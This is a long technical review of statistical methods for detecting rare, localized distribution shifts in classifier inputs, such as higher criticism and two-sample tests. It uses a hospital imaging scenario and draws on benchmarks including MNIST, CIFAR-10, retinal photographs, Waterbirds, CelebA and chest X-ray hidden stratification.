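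The first formula follows from the chi-squared law in the previous section, which requires nε²χ² to be large for detection. For a normal score shifted by Δ, χ² is e^(Δ²) − 1, or roughly n^(2r). This makes nε²χ² about n^(1−2β+2r), which grows only if r exceeds β − 1/2. Most of this evidence comes from scores near 2Δ. Affected images are most common near Δ, but they make up a larger share of the images near 2Δ because the number of ordinary images falls faster as scores rise.

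Once r exceeds 1/4, 2Δ lies beyond √(2 ln n), where a batch contains almost no scores. The chi-squared law then relies on evidence that the batch is unlikely to include, so the second formula replaces it. The best place to look is near √(2 ln n). About n^(1−β) images are affected, and each scores above that level with a probability of roughly n^(−(1−√r)²). The expected number of such scores from affected images grows with n only if 1 − β is greater than (1 − √r)², which gives the second formula.

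The table shows the boundary for a batch of 10,000 images. The last column gives the power of a one-sided test of the mean at α = 5%, assuming the hospital knows the ordinary distribution exactly.

| Affected images | β | r | Shift Δ in standard deviations | Power of a test of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.15 | 8% |
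| 5 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 3.1 | 6% |

### Higher criticism

Higher criticism looks for an excess of high scores at many cutoffs and uses the excess that stands out most from chance. Donoho and Jin trace the idea to a story the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level instead of only at 5%.

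For monitoring, each image gets its own p-value, which is the probability that an ordinary image scores at least as high. Sorting these from smallest to largest gives p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and so on. The statistic is

HC = max over i of (i − np₍ᵢ₎) / √(np₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where i usually runs from 1 to n/2. Here i is the number of images with a p-value of p₍ᵢ₎ or less, np₍ᵢ₎ is the number expected if nothing has changed, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. For example, about 10 of 10,000 ordinary images should have p-values below 0.001. If 25 do, the excess of 15 is about 4.7 standard deviations. Taking the maximum means that the hospital does not have to choose a cutoff, but it also gives chance more opportunities to produce a large value, so the alarm threshold has to be higher than for a single cutoff.

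Donoho and Jin prove that the power of higher criticism approaches 100% everywhere above the boundary, even though the test uses neither ε nor Δ. A Bonferroni test, which uses only the smallest p-value, and the usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate reach the boundary only when β is at least 3/4, where the affected images are fewer and more extreme. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout the range because the ordinary images dominate the sum.

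In about 5% of ordinary batches, the smallest p-value alone pushes the statistic above 4.2, whereas the asymptotic formula for the statistic's typical size, √(2 ln ln n), gives only 2.1 for 10,000 images. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend leaving out p-values below 1/n, which they found helpful in samples of moderate size. The hospital should also set the alarm threshold by simulation rather than from the formula.

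### Ten affected images in 10,000

In the row with ten affected images, the share is 0.1%, so β is 0.75 and the boundary is at r = 0.25, which gives Δ = 2.15. A shift of this size in ten images raises the mean by about 0.002, while the mean varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the same share affected, a test of the mean would need about 1.3 million images to reach 80% power.

The boundary describes a limit as n grows with β and r held fixed, so it does not establish a test's power at 10,000 images. This example also lies exactly on the boundary, which the theorem on higher criticism does not cover. The most informative scores are near 2Δ, or 4.3, but most batches of 10,000 contain no images above that level. The average batch has 0.09 ordinary and 0.16 affected images there.

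Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when at least two images in a batch score above 4, which happens in about 4% of ordinary batches. If ten images are affected and their scores shift by 2.15, the value at the boundary, this rule detects the shift about 13% of the time. If the shift is 3.3, the rule detects it about 80% of the time, while a test of the mean detects it about 9% of the time. Looking at extreme scores is therefore much better than testing the mean, but reliable detection takes a considerably larger shift than the boundary suggests.

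A change that is detectable in theory can be hard to detect even in very large samples. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess at the best cutoff for β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is inside the detectable region. With ten billion scores, 100,000 of them affected, the expected excess is 2.29 standard deviations. This is less than 2.50, the typical value of higher criticism when nothing has changed, according to the asymptotic formula. Donoho and Jin leave open how well the theory describes small samples.

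These tests also need a batch that grows as 1/ε² if the affected images always differ by the same amount, because χ² is then finite. A test that concentrates on the extremes can need a much smaller batch than a test of the mean, but its batch would grow more slowly than 1/ε² only if the affected images became more extreme as they became rarer.

### Replacing the known distribution with a reference sample

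A hospital has to estimate the distribution of ordinary scores from reference data. *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* analyzes a version of higher criticism for this case. At each cutoff t, this version takes the share of reference scores at or below t, subtracts the corresponding share in the deployment batch, and divides by the standard deviation that the difference would have if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the same differences without dividing. Differences in the tail are small but also vary little by chance, so dividing by the standard deviation gives them more weight.

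The two-sample test assumes only that the scores are continuous. It reaches the same detection boundary as it would if the ordinary distribution were known, provided that the reference sample is at least as large as the deployment batch and the two grow in proportion. An alarm on a single marked image requires a much larger reference sample, 60 times the size of the batch.

The simulations used 100,000 scores in each sample. With normal scores and 100 affected cases, two-sample higher criticism came close to the best possible test, which is given the ordinary distribution, the share of affected cases and the shift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and rank-sum tests had no useful power. With only ten affected cases, higher criticism fell well short of the best possible test, although in theory both have the same detection boundary. A tail-run test counts how many of the highest scores come from the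 new sample before the first reference score appears, and it did better than higher criticism. O'Brien made the same count in the Mayo Clinic trial.

### Data with heavy tails

If the scores of ordinary images follow a normal distribution, extreme scores are very rare. Many real measurements have heavier tails, which makes a high score weaker evidence of a shift. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) shows that higher criticism can fall short of the detection boundary for such data, while a scan statistic reaches it. A scan statistic counts the scores between two cutoffs and searches all pairs of cutoffs for the largest excess over the expected count.

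The Cauchy distribution, a standard example of heavy tails, shows the difference. Among 10,000 Cauchy scores, about 32 exceed 100, but on average fewer than one lies between 99 and 101. If ten scores shift upward by 100, about five of them land above 100, where they are hard to distinguish from chance variation in the usual count of about 32. About five, including some of the same scores, land between 99 and 101, where they are easy to notice.

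If the probability that an ordinary score exceeds t falls as t^(−a), tests that count scores above a cutoff need a shift that grows as n^((2β−1)/a), while the scan statistic needs one that grows as n^((2β−1)/(a+1)). For Cauchy scores, a is 1, so with ten affected images in 10,000 the required shifts are on the order of 100 and 10, respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The scan statistic checks about n² intervals, which limited the simulations of Arias-Castro and Ying to 30,000 scores. It did better than higher criticism when the tails were very heavy and worse when they were lighter, even for distributions where theory favors it in larger samples. It also depends on the affected scores lying close together. If a new scanner raised some scores by 20 and others by 200, no narrow interval would contain many of them.

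### Where the score comes from

All these tests use a single number for each input, and most require that number to be extreme for the affected inputs. In a clinical trial, the number is the patient's improvement, and at a polluted site, the concentration of a chemical. X-rays and written requests don't come with such a number, so whoever runs the test has to construct one, for example from the classifier's confidence or from the distance between an image's features and those of the reference images.

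To reveal ten affected images among 10,000, the score has to separate affected from ordinary images very well, and a score that seems accurate by ordinary standards can be too weak. If scores for both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a shift of 2.15 standard deviations means that a random affected image scores higher than a random ordinary one 94% of the time. The shift of 3.3 that gave about 80% power in the example corresponds to 99%.

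A score can also detect one change well but miss another. Image sharpness might expose a faulty scanner, but it would probably not reveal patients with an unfamiliar disease, because their images would be about as sharp as usual. If the hospital has no examples of the affected images to train a suitable score on, it could monitor many scores and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 32 scores, the correction raises the cutoff for a single high value among 10,000 images from about 4.4 to about 5.1 standard deviations, so affected images have to be more extreme to be detected.

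When a known subgroup becomes more common, its images need not be outliers, but the score still has to rank them high. If X-rays of the rare lung disease score high, a rise in their share puts more of the deployment batch in the upper tail of the scores, and two-sample higher criticism can detect the difference by comparing that tail with the reference sample's.

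## Image experiments on detection rate, batch size and affected share

A hospital's existing image classifier is a convenient source of scores because it assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. Rabanser and colleagues compared shift tests and found that such probabilities worked better than any other features they tried. They also measured how the detection rate depends on the batch size and on the share of inputs affected, down to 10%. Several later studies have repeated or extended their comparison.

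### Ten kinds of shift at three affected shares

The comparison used two public collections of small images, each with ten classes and 10,000 test images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles. Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, for example by adding noise, rotating and zooming, or making tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. They compared batches of 10 to 10,000 of these images with unaltered ones at α = 5% and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

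The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities and applied the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the percentage of trials in which this method raised an alarm, averaged over ten kinds of shift. Each entry is based on about 100 trials, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Affected share | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
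| 10% | 11% | 24% | 25% | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 53% | 68% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

The test did about as well with 10,000 images, 10% of them altered, as with 100 images, all of them altered. This hundredfold ratio in sample size matches the 1/ε² law, but the ratio is smaller elsewhere in the table, where the averages combine easy and hard shifts in different proportions.

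The law is easier to check on a single kind of shift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats the noise experiments with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on individual features and reports the smallest batch at which the median p-value fell below 5%, which means an alarm in at least half of the trials. The smallest batch was 50 images when all of them were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when 10% were. Halving the share quadrupled the batch, as the law predicts. For a 10% share, the law predicts about 5,000 images, which is consistent with the result because no batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 was tested.

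MMD did worse in the same experiments. The study ran it on at most 1,000 images, and at that size its median p-value was below 0.05 only when every image was noisy. When 10% of the images were noisy, the median p-value stayed near 0.4, so the test had hardly any power.

### What the 10% figures average over

Detection rates varied widely between the shifts averaged in the table. Across all three affected shares, with 10,000 images, the best method detected the weakest noise in 10% of trials and the strongest in all of them. A hospital therefore could not use the 66% figure to estimate its chance of detecting a particular change.

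The 10% row also includes two kinds of shift that changed far more than 10% of the batch. In one, Rabanser and colleagues kept only images from a single class and rotated, moved or zoomed 10% of them. In the other, they altered half of the images and removed 10% of one class. The test detected both in every trial with 500 or more images. Excluding these two lowers the average detection rate at a 10% share from 54% to about 43% with 1,000 images, and from 66% to about 58% with 10,000.

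Another kind of shift only removed images from one class. Removing 10% of a class that makes up a tenth of the images lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, a much smaller change than the shift's label suggests. This is the closest the benchmark comes to a rare shift, but the paper does not report its detection rate separately. Even a test that only counted images of that class would need about 16,000 images per sample to reach 80% power, and each collection has only 10,000 test images.

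The same limit makes these collections unsuitable for studying smaller shares. A test that follows the 1/ε² law and needs 5,000 images at a 10% share would need about 500,000 at a 1% share.

Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift that nobody had simulated. They expected the training and test images of MNIST to have the same distribution, but their tests detected a difference. To find out why, they trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and looked at the images it was most confident about, many of which were sixes. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centered. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on only the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is a real case of localized drift in about a tenth of the inputs, although it did not make the digit classifier less accurate.

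### When outlier detection helps

Because shifts at a 10% share were hard to detect, Rabanser and colleagues suggested that outlier detection might work better for them. An outlier detector scores each image separately, so the other 90% of the batch cannot dilute the evidence from an affected image. The suggestion is reasonable for heavy noise, which makes each affected image look strange, but outlier detection cannot work when a shift changes only the class proportions.

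Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with ODIN, a widely used detector. ODIN adjusts the classifier's confidence in each prediction to make it more informative, then treats the image as an outlier if the adjusted confidence is low. They set the threshold so that ODIN flagged 5% of ordinary images.

In the first experiment, a digit classifier was trained on MNIST without the digit 5, and the detector flagged 80% of the fives shown afterwards. In the second, the training images included fives, and the new images were again all fives. The detector flagged only 4% of them, slightly below its rate for ordinary images. Each five was normal on its own, even though a batch consisting entirely of fives is plainly abnormal.

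These rates also indicate how well the detector would find a rare shift. If fives were new and made up 1% of a batch, the share of flagged images would rise from 5% to 5.75%. Detecting this rise with 80% power would take about 5,500 images, assuming the hospital knew the ordinary rate exactly. That is far fewer than most tests of averages would need, but far more than the minimum of 156, because most of the flagged images would still be false alarms. If fives were already familiar and became more common by one percentage point, the share of flagged images would only change from 5% to 4.99%, so more images would help little.

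Outlier detection is a good choice for inputs from a source unlike anything in the reference sample, such as patients with a disease absent from the classifier's training data, but a poor choice when a familiar subgroup becomes more common. For localized drift, its usefulness depends on whether the subgroup's new images look unusual individually.

Replacing ODIN with a better detector does not remove the problem entirely. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, for a score computed from one input at a time, moving probability between different inputs with the same score can create shifts that leave the score's distribution unchanged. Any test that uses only this score then raises an alarm exactly as often as it would without the shift. A hospital can reduce this risk by using several scores that respond to different properties of an image.

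### Retinal photographs

Medical images are larger and more varied than digits, and the subgroups in them are real. In the 2024 retinal study, Koch and colleagues used 130,486 photographs from 31,805 patients in a Californian screening program for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. They compared a classifier test that used a deep neural network, MMD with a kernel that another network learned from the data, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the output of the disease-grading model, a method Rabanser and colleagues had used earlier.

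The table gives detection rates for the first two tests on batches drawn entirely from one subgroup.

| Deployment batch contains only | Test | 30 images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier test | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 31% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of the lowest accepted quality | Classifier test | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 11% | 15% | 42% |
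| Women | Classifier test | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 8% | 12% | 18% |

The classifier test used sharper images than MMD, which compares every pair of images and ran out of memory at full resolution. With equally small images, the classifier test still detected other eye diseases in 94% of trials and low-quality images in 45% at a batch size of 100, so resolution explains only part of its lead over MMD. Its detection rate for low-quality images fell further, from 81% to 6% at the same batch size, when Koch and colleagues replaced the test's network with a shallow one.

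The batch sizes in the table exclude the images used to train the tests. Both tests were first trained on 1,000 images from each distribution, so a hospital testing a batch of 100 would need 1,100 images from the deployment period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests need no training. They detected every 100-image batch from patients with other eye diseases, presumably because these diseases affect the grading model's output. They did worse on most of the other shifts.

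A batch containing only women was the hardest to detect because even experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier test reached a detection rate of 79% only after training on 30,000 images to learn what distinguishes the two groups. It used another 500 images to check whether the batch differed. In an earlier version of the study from 2023, Koch and colleagues trained on the full set of about 78,000 images and reached 78% with a test batch of only 100.

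Detecting a rare shift would require much more training data, because at a 1% share only about 300 of 30,000 training images would come from the changed source.

By contrast, photographs too poor for a doctor to interpret, which were absent from the reference sample, were easy to detect. The classifier test detected a batch of them every time with 100 training images and about 50 test images. As with the digit 5, a new kind of image took much less data to detect than a change in the proportions of familiar ones.

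### How strong the weakest retinal shift was

Koch and colleagues made low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to enter the deployment batch. All three tests detected the shift less often at smaller factors. The detection rate fell least for the classifier test, which in the 2023 version still detected the shift reliably at a factor of 5.

A factor of 5 sounds like a modest change, but its effect depends on how common the subgroup was to begin with. About 40% of the images had the lowest accepted quality grade. If these were the images that Koch and colleagues made more likely, a factor of 5 raises their share to

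(5 × 0.40)/(5 × 0.40 + 0.60) ≈ 77%.

In the mixture model, this means about 62% of the batch came from the new source. The weakest shift in this experiment was therefore stronger than the shift in the middle row of Rabanser and colleagues' results. The same factor would raise a subgroup's share from 1% to about 4.8%, giving an affected share of about 3.8%, which would be far harder to detect.

### Why shifts toward rarer ethnic groups were easier to detect

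In the retinal study, Koch and colleagues created batches in which all patients belonged to one ethnic group. The tests detected these batches more easily when the group was rarer in the reference sample, which seems to contradict the rule that rare subgroups are hard to monitor. With a test batch of 500, the classifier test needed 100 training images to detect a batch of White patients every time, and 500 to do the same for Asian patients or for patients of African descent. For Latin American patients, who made up 69% of the dataset, it needed 2,000 training images to come close to perfect detection, and the other two tests failed.

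The explanation is that the whole batch came from the group. Suppose a group makes up a share π of the reference sample, R is the distribution of its images and S is the distribution of everyone else's. The reference distribution is then P = πR + (1 − π)S. If the deployment batch contains only this group, Q equals R, and

Q − P = (1 − π)(R − S).

The factor 1 − π is the rise in the group's share. For Latin American patients the share rose from 69% to 100%, so the tests had to detect a shift only 31% as large as the difference between their images and everyone else's. Asian patients made up about 6% of the dataset, so their share rose by about 94 percentage points. If both groups' images were equally distinctive, detecting the shift toward Latin American patients would require about nine times as many images as detecting the shift toward Asian patients.

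In practice, a small group is more likely to grow by a few percentage points than to replace everyone else. If the share of Asian patients doubled from about 6% to about 12%, the difference between P and Q would be a seventeenth as large as in the experiment. Under the 1/ε² law, detecting this difference would take nearly 300 times as many images. The experiment is relevant to a hospital that starts using the model in a clinic with a very different population, but it does not measure how well the tests detect gradual changes in a mixed population.

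The same formula helps to explain why a shift in patient sex was hard to detect. Women already made up 60% of the reference sample, so an all-women batch differed from it by only 40% of the very small difference between images of women and men.

Shifts toward groups too small for these experiments can also matter. Of all ethnic groups, the grading model had the lowest sensitivity for Native American patients, missing half of the cases that needed referral, although this estimate comes from only 261 test images. These patients made up less than 1% of the dataset, and Koch and colleagues did not simulate a shift toward them.

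### Later detectors

Newer tests have improved detection mostly for shifts that affect a large part of the batch. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) reran Rabanser and colleagues' benchmark with software that automatically selects and combines prediction models. The software learns a function that gives high values to reference images and low values to deployment images, and the test compares the function's averages on held-out data. With 10,000 images, the test detected every shift that affected the whole batch, compared with 86% for the earlier method. When shifts affected only 10% of the batch, it detected 24% of them with 100 images, 52% with 1,000 and 68% with 10,000, almost the same as the earlier method.

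An ordinary classifier test uses only the classifier's accuracy and ignores its confidence about each image. Kübler and colleagues ran the same classifier with and without this confidence information, which helped more when the affected share was small. With 1,000 images and an affected share of 10%, using it raised the detection rate from 32% to 50%. When all images were affected, it raised the rate only from 76% to 80%. A likely reason is that in a mostly ordinary batch, the evidence comes from a few images about which the classifier is very confident, and a count of correct classifications gives them no more weight than the rest.

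In the image experiments, the choice of features also determined which shifts a test could detect. Tests on the class probabilities detected weak noise in only 3% of trials, even with 10,000 images, while tests on the raw pixels detected it in 80%. For several other shifts, the class probabilities worked better, particularly in small batches.

In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) measured how far the activity each image produced in one layer of the classifier was from the average activity for each class, then ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on these distances. Using the distances instead of the classifier's output raised the average detection rate across their experiments from 25% to 41% with 100 images and from 59% to 80% with 1,000. The smallest affected share they tested was 25%. They saw no improvement when only the class proportions changed, so the method may not help when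 a familiar subgroup becomes more common.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 rarely vary the affected share. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) blurs, distorts or adds noise to CIFAR-10 images and varies the severity of the damage. Its modified classifier test keeps more of its power when the classifier is weak. This could help with rare shifts, which provide few examples to learn from, but the paper's image experiments do not test this. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) includes a benchmark with a localized change in 10% of the data, but the benchmark uses samples of 20,000 single numbers rather than images.

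*LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses situations like a hospital's, where there are many reference inputs but only a few new ones. Splitting such a small batch into training and test data would leave too little for either, so the method learns only from the reference sample. It computes several scores of how unusual an input is, such as its distance from the nearest reference inputs, and gives more weight to scores that are stable on ordinary data but respond to small disturbances. With 100 reference images from CIFAR-10 and a batch of four images altered to fool a classifier, it raised an alarm in 97% of trials, compared with 52% for the next best method.

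But all four images in that batch were altered. The paper's only test of a small affected share uses artificial data with ten features, in which 15% of the new inputs form a tight cluster four standard deviations from the center. With 4,000 reference inputs, the method detected this change in 17% of trials with a batch of 20, 56% with 100 and 83% with 200. Someone who knew the cluster's direction could raise an alarm at the first input more than 3.5 standard deviations out in that direction, and would need ten inputs to detect the change 80% of the time.

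The gap would probably widen at smaller shares. Tian and colleagues average each score over the batch before combining the scores, so ordinary inputs dilute the signal as they do in a test of the mean. If the required batch grows as 1/ε², where ε is the affected share, a 1% share would take about 45,000 inputs and a correspondingly larger reference sample. Someone who knew the direction of the shift would need about 161 inputs.

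## What subpopulation-shift benchmarks measure

The image experiments scored tests by how often they raised an alarm, but a larger body of research on rare groups scores the model instead. Researchers name the groups in advance, measure the model's accuracy on each, and report the lowest figure, called worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy shows how badly a model does on a rare group, but not whether a hospital monitoring the model's inputs would notice that the group had grown or changed.

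### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced two widely used benchmarks in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the correct answer. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so a classifier can do well by looking only at the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

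The other benchmark uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier has to predict whether a person is blond, and the misleading feature is gender, because few of the men are blond.

With standard training, average test accuracy on CelebA was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 41.1%. The gap did not show up in training accuracy, which was 99.9% even for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues tried Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Group DRO alone made no difference, because the model could still memorize its training images. When they also stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell to 91.8%.

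Accuracy on a rare group is uncertain when the test set contains few examples of it. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a measured accuracy of 89% on them has a margin of error of almost five percentage points. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues could create more test images of the rare combinations of bird and background, so they placed half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images but more than 10% of the test images. The average accuracy they report weights each group by its share of the training data, which gives a higher score than a plain average over the test images would give the same model.

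### Online comments and product reviews

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Its CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or nontoxic. The 16 groups combine each of eight identities that a comment may mention with each of the two labels. The group with the lowest accuracy is not necessarily the smallest. For one model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), accuracy was lowest, at 44.0%, on nontoxic comments that mention Black people, so the model flagged more than half of them as toxic.

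The table compares standard training with Group DRO results from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Each pair gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Smallest training group | Standard training | Group DRO, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 images (1.2%) | 97.3% / 60.0% (2019) | 92.7% / 90.6% |
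| CelebA | 1,387 images (0.9%) | 94.8% / 41.1% (2019) | 92.6% / 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 1,003 comments (0.7%) | 92.2% / 56.0% (2020) | 89.9% / 69.0% |

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy has nearly closed on Waterbirds and CelebA for models trained with group labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves out Waterbirds because existing methods already do so well on it and some of its labels are wrong. On CivilComments, Group DRO does no better than in 2020, when it reached 70.0%. Standard training still leaves large gaps. On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 90.7% on average and 64.9% on the worst group.

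Another task in *WILDS* is to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, with each reviewer as a group. There are too many reviewers to score the worst one reliably, so the benchmark uses the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy. Accuracy was 71.9% on average and 53.8% for that reviewer, and Group DRO did not improve either figure.

### New subclasses at test time

In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, every group appears in the training data. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) instead tested models on groups absent from the training data. It merged the classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into broader ones such as "dog," then used some of the original classes for training and the others for testing. For example, a model might be trained on poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians as dogs.

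Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, although people given a similar task did only slightly worse on the new subclasses. Retraining the model's last layer on the new subclasses recovered part of the lost accuracy. Training methods designed to make models robust to noise and other image changes raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

*BREEDS* has no rare group. It balances the subclasses, and every test image comes from a subclass absent from training, so the shift affects 100% of the inputs. Santurkar and colleagues mention that the same method could create milder shifts, in which familiar subclasses become more or less common. A batch of familiar dog breeds with 1% Dalmatians, an unseen breed, would test a monitor well, but the standard *BREEDS* tasks don't include one.

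### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They describe each input x by its core features, which determine the class y, and by attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y|x) = [P(core|y)/P(core)] × [P(a|y, core)/P(a|core)] × P(y).

They assume that the first factor is the same in training and deployment. A shift can change the second factor, which describes how attributes and classes go together, or the third, which describes how common each class is. These changes produce four basic types of shift, and a dataset can contain several.

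The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed when Yang and colleagues retrained only the final part of the model on balanced data.

| Type of shift | Situation in the training data | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute usually accompanies one class, as water does waterbirds | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | 0.0 |
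| Class imbalance | Some classes are much rarer than others | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attributes are missing altogether, as in *BREEDS* | −0.4 |

Balancing the data for the earlier layers, which extract the features, helped only with attribute imbalance, by just 1.1 points. Gains on individual datasets also differed by type of imbalance. The best method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with strong class imbalance, but only from 68.6% to 68.7% on MIMIC-CXR, where attribute imbalance dominates.

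These results suggest that retraining works well when the rare group is already in the training data and differs in its class or in a misleading attribute. Retraining offers little protection against new groups, so monitoring matters more for them.

Yang and colleagues also found that overall accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing between models. On six datasets, the model version with the highest overall accuracy had a worst-group accuracy that averaged 15 percentage points below the highest achieved by any version. On CheXpert, the gap was 31 points. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduced the average gap to 1.8 points.

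In several datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of that class were wrong. Worst-group accuracy can miss these errors because accuracy on patients with a rare disease, for example, measures how many of them the model finds, but not how many healthy patients it wrongly flags.

### Hidden stratification

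Worst-group accuracy can only be measured if someone has identified the groups. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied medical datasets whose labels combine several conditions. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumors that look different and carry different risks, and a model may do badly on one kind without anyone noticing. The researchers call this hidden stratification and tried three ways to find the affected subgroups.

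An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It found only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which affect the narrow part of the thigh bone near the hip. The subtle fractures made up 6% of all fractures but nearly a third of those the model missed.

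They also divided a dataset of bone X-rays, labeled only "normal" or "abnormal," into subgroups. Here they measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random abnormal image scores higher than a random normal one. The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Only 60% of the joint disease cases were originally labeled abnormal, so poor labels may explain part of the low score. Listing subgroups takes a lot of expert time, and the expert may omit the one that matters.

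Another way is to look for a pattern in the model's errors. A radiologist did this for a model trained on part of a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to recognize 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had a drain.

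The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain, and 0.77 for cases without one. It had apparently learned to recognize the drain, which is a treatment, as well as the disease. The model therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment. The overall AUC hid this problem because most of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains.

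The third way is to cluster images automatically by the model's internal features and compare the clusters' error rates. This simple method worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on the bone X-rays, where the two clusters contained similar shares of implants and of joint disease. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests a general reason for such failures. Training tends to remove variation that is irrelevant to the task from a network's internal features, so those features may not separate the subgroup.

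Later studies support the chest drain finding. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, on other patients. CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothorax cases without a drain, and its score improved as the share of cases with drains increased. A change in that share can therefore raise or lower the score even when the model stays the same.

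*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the test data had equal shares of chest drains. A hospital that monitored performance by sex might notice the gap but miss its cause.

The standard labels still don't include drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had to train a separate classifier to find drains in CheXpert, and discarded the images about which the classifier was uncertain. A hospital that wanted to track drains would have to do the same work.

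### Measuring harm and measuring detection

Suppose a rare group grows so that it supplies an additional share ε of the inputs. If the model's accuracy is A_P on the original mix of inputs and A_R on the group, overall accuracy falls by

ε(A_P − A_R).

A subpopulation-shift benchmark measures A_R, the model's accuracy on the rare group. The batch size needed to detect the group's growth depends on ε and on how distinctive the group's inputs are, but not on A_R, so two groups with the same accuracy can require very different batch sizes.

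Worst-group accuracy also corresponds to a much larger shift than a monitor is likely to face. Sagawa and colleagues define the goal as good performance on every mixture of the groups. Since a mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. The CelebA score thus describes performance in a deployment where every photograph shows a blond man. Even a weak monitor would probably detect that shift, but it could easily miss an increase in the share of blond men from 0.85% to 1.7%.

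The table shows how many photographs a monitor would need to detect this doubling with 80% power at α = 5%. It assumes two samples of equal size, standard training, and the accuracies from 2019.

| What the monitor compares | Photographs per sample |
|---|---|
| Share of blond men, with every photograph's group known | 2,700 |
| Share of men whom the classifier calls blond | at least 6,700 |
| Overall accuracy, with every correct answer known | 38,000 |
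| Mean of a feature on which blond men lie one standard deviation from the average | 213,000 |

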